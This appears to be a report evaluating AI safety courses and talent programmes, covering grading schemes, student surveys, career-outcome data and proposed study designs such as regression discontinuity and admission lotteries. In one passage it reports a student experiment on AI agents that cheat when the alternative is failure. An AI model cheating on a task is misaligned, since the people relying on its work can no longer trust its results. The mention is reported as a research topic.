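The Princeton University grading rules don't mention AI tools, but the debate format offers some protection against their use. Although a presenter can have a chatbot write the eight-minute opening, someone on the presenter's side has to answer critics' questions on the spot, such as why the researchers tested only one model. The two-page reading responses are easier to fake because staff graded them for effort and thoughtfulness, which a chatbot can imitate. However, the responses were only part of a participation grade worth 15%.

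Scott Niekum lets his students at UMass Amherst use AI for everything except short in-class quizzes, which are worth 20% of the grade. He explains in the syllabus that he gives the quizzes because he allows AI everywhere else. They cover basic points from the readings and homework, and students who did that work without relying too heavily on AI shouldn't need to study for them.

The quizzes are a fairly mild deterrent to submitting AI-written work. A student who got full marks for such work would finish with 80% (a B−) after scoring zero on every quiz, or 90% (an A−) with half marks on the quizzes. Full marks on the other work would be difficult, though, because the final project must include a new idea and experimental results.

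The quizzes test recall and the project tests what a student can do with AI's help, so neither measures whether the student could design a good experiment alone. Some instructors may not mind, since few researchers now work without AI tools, but a student who can't tell a good experiment from a bad one will also struggle to check what an AI proposes.

Doctoral students on Fazl Barez's five-day course at Oxford had to take part in four labs and write a 1,500-word report on one way alignment can fail. The university told them to work on the report in their own time and in the labs after finishing the day's exercises. It was due the Monday after the course. A chatbot could write this report more easily than it could do any of the other assignments described here. Students only needed to pass, so they had little to gain from a better report. Staff could also watch them do the practical work,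 but the report would still be poor evidence of what they had understood.

Other courses weight similar work differently. In UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025), a final quiz made up 25% of the grade. The Fields Institute course is graded entirely on a final project, which students present over the last two weeks.

| Course | Project | Homework and reading | Quizzes | Debates and participation |
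|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton University | 50% | Included in participation | None | 50% |
| UMass Amherst | 40% | 40% | 20% | Attendance required |
| UC San Diego | 25% | 45% | 25% | 5% |
| Fields Institute | 100% | None | None | None |

### Who gets in

Homework Zero also limits what can be learned from Harvard's results. Staff chose 65 students from the 274 people who had registered interest, based on their homework, interest and background, though some of those not chosen probably never did the homework. The students therefore wanted to be there and could already retrain a model, so they might have produced good projects with very little teaching.

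The programming task may also have led applicants to expect more programming than the course involved. One student enjoyed the task and was surprised, as were some classmates, that the class was mostly reading.

### What Harvard's students reported

Harvard received responses from 44 of the 65 students, or 68%, but not everyone answered every question. The scores are out of 5.

| Question | Answers | Course | Department average |
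|---|---|---|---|
| Course overall | 35 | 4.43 | 3.99 |
| Materials | 34 | 4.41 | 4.13 |
| Assignments | 32 | 4.19 | 3.79 |
| Feedback on work | 32 | 3.59 | 3.68 |
| Instructor overall | 29 | 4.55 | 4.40 |

The overall score is good even allowing for the missing answers. The 30 students who skipped the question would have had to average about 3.5 to bring the whole class down to the department's figure of 3.99. That could have happened, but the comparison would be harsh because the department's figure also leaves out students who didn't answer.

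The low score for feedback is harder to interpret. With 32 answers that varied this much, the standard error is about 0.23, so a gap of 0.09 could easily be chance. In the comments, one student wrote "Barely any feedback" and another called the feedback thorough, possibly because they dealt with different teaching assistants.

More specific complaints were that staff announced the final project late, leaving about a month for it, and didn't always have the grading criteria ready when they set the work. One group didn't know how closely its midterm results had to match the original paper's. This is a serious gap because the point of assigning a replication is that staff can check it easily.

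Of the 32 students who rated the course's difficulty, 17 called it moderate, 10 easy or very easy, and five difficult. Barak had said he would expect more of students because they had AI. He may not have raised his expectations enough for the 10 who found the course easy, or Homework Zero may have selected students who would find most courses easy.

None of this measures learning directly. Twenty-two of 29 students gave the top rating when asked whether assignments had helped them develop research skills for a possible dissertation. They may well be right, but nobody tested those skills at the start and end of term.

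Harvard also asked whether the course had affected students' plans for study or work. The average was 3.63 out of 5, and 18 of 32 answered "quite a bit" or "very much so". The answers don't show how plans changed, so someone who had planned to work on AI safety and decided against it could have given the highest answer.

The teaching staff's own form got replies from only 21 of 69 people, or 30%. According to ChatGPT's summary of the replies, some students became more interested in safety research, especially those early in their careers, while the course confirmed other students' existing plans. The summary doesn't include the number of students in either group. The same students may have answered both surveys, so the replies can't be added together.

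The students' research is easier to inspect because Harvard published the final projects online. Students also wrote for the forum LessWrong, where a page for the Harvard class lists 11 of their posts. About half are lecture notes and the rest are mostly experiments, including one on AI agents that cheat when the alternative is failure. None had comments, and the highest score from readers' votes was 15, compared with 109 for Barak's own post about the course. This suggests that few people noticed the students' work, but it doesn't show that the work was bad. It would be more useful to know how many projects became published papers a year or two later.

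### What outside programmes measure

Reading groups like MAIA's produce very little work that anyone could grade. But some larger programmes outside universities have collected more data on results than the universities have.

ARENA surveyed all 26 people who finished its bootcamp in June 2026, asking the same questions at the start and the end. Participants rated themselves out of 10.

| Self-rating | Before | After |
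|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Evaluating language models | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Building an agent with PPO, a common training algorithm | 2.9 | 7.6 |
| Confidence that technical AI safety is the right career | 7.4 | 8.7 |

Only one ARENA participant had dropped out, so missing answers aren't much of a problem. The main problem is that people judge their own skill poorly. Beginners who don't know how much there is to learn may rate themselves too high at first, which would hide some of their improvement. ARENA tried to check this by asking participants at the end how accurate their first ratings had been. Most thought their ratings had been about right, a significant minority thought they had been too low, and two thought they had been too high.

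The gain in building a PPO agent is the most convincing because it concerns a specific task. ARENA could make this evidence much stronger by asking participants to build one without help before and after the program. It already gives applicants a coding test, so adding a second test at the end would be a small change.

How much participants enjoyed ARENA is a poor guide to the programme's quality. Participants rated their enjoyment 8.9 out of 10 in September 2025, 9.7 in early 2026 and 8.8 in summer 2026. The summer group slept in rooms without air conditioning during heatwaves and commuted 40 minutes each way, so their lower score may have had nothing to do with the teaching, which included a good deal of new material.

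Six of the 26 ARENA participants (23%) had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up by the end of the bootcamp. ARENA reports that all six had received their offers before it began, so the bootcamp can't have got them those jobs.

### Following people for longer

In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) reports that 67% of participants in BlueDot Impact's course attended the eighth session and 50% submitted a project. Judges rated 56% of the submitted projects as high quality, so 28% of all participants produced a high-quality project, compared with 15% in the previous round. BlueDot also changed how it recruited judges, so some of that improvement could reflect the judging.

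Jones thought participants picked up knowledge very well, but that the course was only "okay, but not excellent" at developing motivation and skills. In his view, most people's ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones went from poor to okay. This result is believable for a 20-hour project, and probably for many university projects too.

BlueDot's most informative career data cover the 2022 round of its alignment course, which accepted 342 people. In 2024, staff looked them up online and sent them a survey. Staff estimated that 18 (5%) had been working on AI safety when they were accepted and that 123 (36%) were doing so more or less full time by 2024.

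Most of the 105 additional people working in AI safety after BlueDot's course would probably have ended up there anyway. When they applied, 85 of them had already said they wanted to work in the field, and BlueDot thinks the course helped them get there sooner or do better work. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believes most of them would be doing something else without the course. The course cost about £150,000, or £440 per participant. That is £1,400 for each of the 105 people, or £7,500 each if only the 20 are counted.

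Both figures are rough. BlueDot had no reliable attendance records in 2022, so some of the 123 may have barely taken part. Some of the 20 might have become interested in AI safety without the course, since ChatGPT came out that November. But the lower figure is a much better starting point because it at least takes into account what people had planned to do.

The current BlueDot Impact website says that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. It doesn't define an impactful role or explain how BlueDot calculated the percentage. If 300 of 1,000 graduates replied to a survey and 75 of them had such roles, that would be 25% of respondents but could be as low as 7.5% of all graduates.

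Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* is an outside evaluation of a research programme that began in 2018. Arb Research independently traced the careers of 101 participants because survey replies tend to come from people with strong opinions. Survey answers also suggested that the camp had turned four people into safety researchers. If none of the people who didn't reply had changed direction because of the camp, that was four out of 249, or 1.6%. Arb Research preferred an estimate of 7.9%, nearly five times as high.

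Another survey covers alumni of MATS, a fellowship that pairs about 120 people at a time with experienced researchers. It had 123 respondents from several years, and successful alumni were more likely to reply, according to the analysis. Publication rates were between 64% and 100% in the groups up to 7.1, but 40% and 33% in the latest two. The later groups had had less time to publish, so the drop probably doesn't mean that the fellowship got worse. According to the analysis's written summary, alumni credited connections and a stronger CV more often than better skills, but skills rank first in its table.

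### A study that could show an effect

Universities and outside programmes share the problem that they mostly study the people they admitted. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes outside universities, including ARENA, BlueDot, AI Safety Camp and MATS. None had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. The audit led ML4Good, which wasn't one of the 17, to publish its own assessment and plan a comparison group for its next round.

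Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who only just got a place with those who only just missed one, a method statisticians call a regression discontinuity design. Suppose a programme scores applications out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 70. People who scored 70 or 71 are probably much like those who scored 68 or 69, because no panel can judge applications that precisely. If many more of the first group are working in AI safety 18 months later, the programme is the most likely reason.

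Programmes already have applicants' scores, and most people's jobs are visible online, so nobody would need to fill in a survey. Using applicants' data would require their consent or another legal basis. The researchers should publish their definition of success before looking at the results, and have someone who doesn't know who was admitted decide whether each person meets it.

The biggest practical difficulty is small sample sizes. Suppose 40% of admitted applicants and 30% of near-misses go on to work in AI safety. With 30 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 24 percentage points either way, so researchers could easily miss the effect or even see signs that the programme did harm. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take about 350 people in each group, so Thomas-Walters recommends combining data from several programmes.

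Some admission systems also don't have a clean cut-off. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round of MATS. For its empirical track, language models graded the applications, and the score was

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

About 600 people passed this stage, but mentors then made their own choices, and MATS offered only about 120 places. If the fellowship raises someone's chance of a safety career by 20 percentage points, and one in ten people just above the cut-off gets a place, then people just above the cut-off would be only two points more likely to have a safety career than people just below it. That difference is too small to detect with a few hundred people.

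Organisers' more fundamental objection is that a study of people near the cut-off would never include the strongest participants. One organiser who had worked with ML4Good wrote that the programme exists mostly for its best three participants, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help.

That is often true, but there are probably important exceptions. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, would not exist without MATS. One such case could be worth more than dozens of ordinary jobs but barely change an average. The near-miss study is more useful for deciding whether a programme should admit ten more people than for deciding whether it should exist.

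Even a clear effect on whether students get jobs might overstate a course's benefit to the field. If an employer has one vacancy and two equally good applicants, a course that helps one of them get the job hasn't added a researcher to the field. To find out how often this happens, someone would have to ask employers whom they would have hired instead. Applicants rejected by the course may also join a similar programme, in which case a study comparing them with accepted students compares two programmes and could make both look useless.

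A university could avoid several of these problems by measuring learning instead of careers. Suppose 90 applicants qualify through Homework Zero for a class with 65 places. Staff could admit the best 40, then draw lots among the other 50 for the remaining 25 places. At the end of term, all 50 people in the draw would get the same unfamiliar safety paper, whose experiment has a serious flaw. They would have an hour to find the flaw and propose a better experiment. Graders wouldn't know who had taken the course.

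Comparing 25 lottery winners with 25 losers would reliably detect only a large effect, about 0.8 standard deviations. If the university repeated the lottery for four years, it could detect an effect half that size. Some applicants would think a lottery unfair, but it would apply only to people whom staff couldn't confidently rank. Those who lost could get first claim on a place the next year, since they would already have taken the test.
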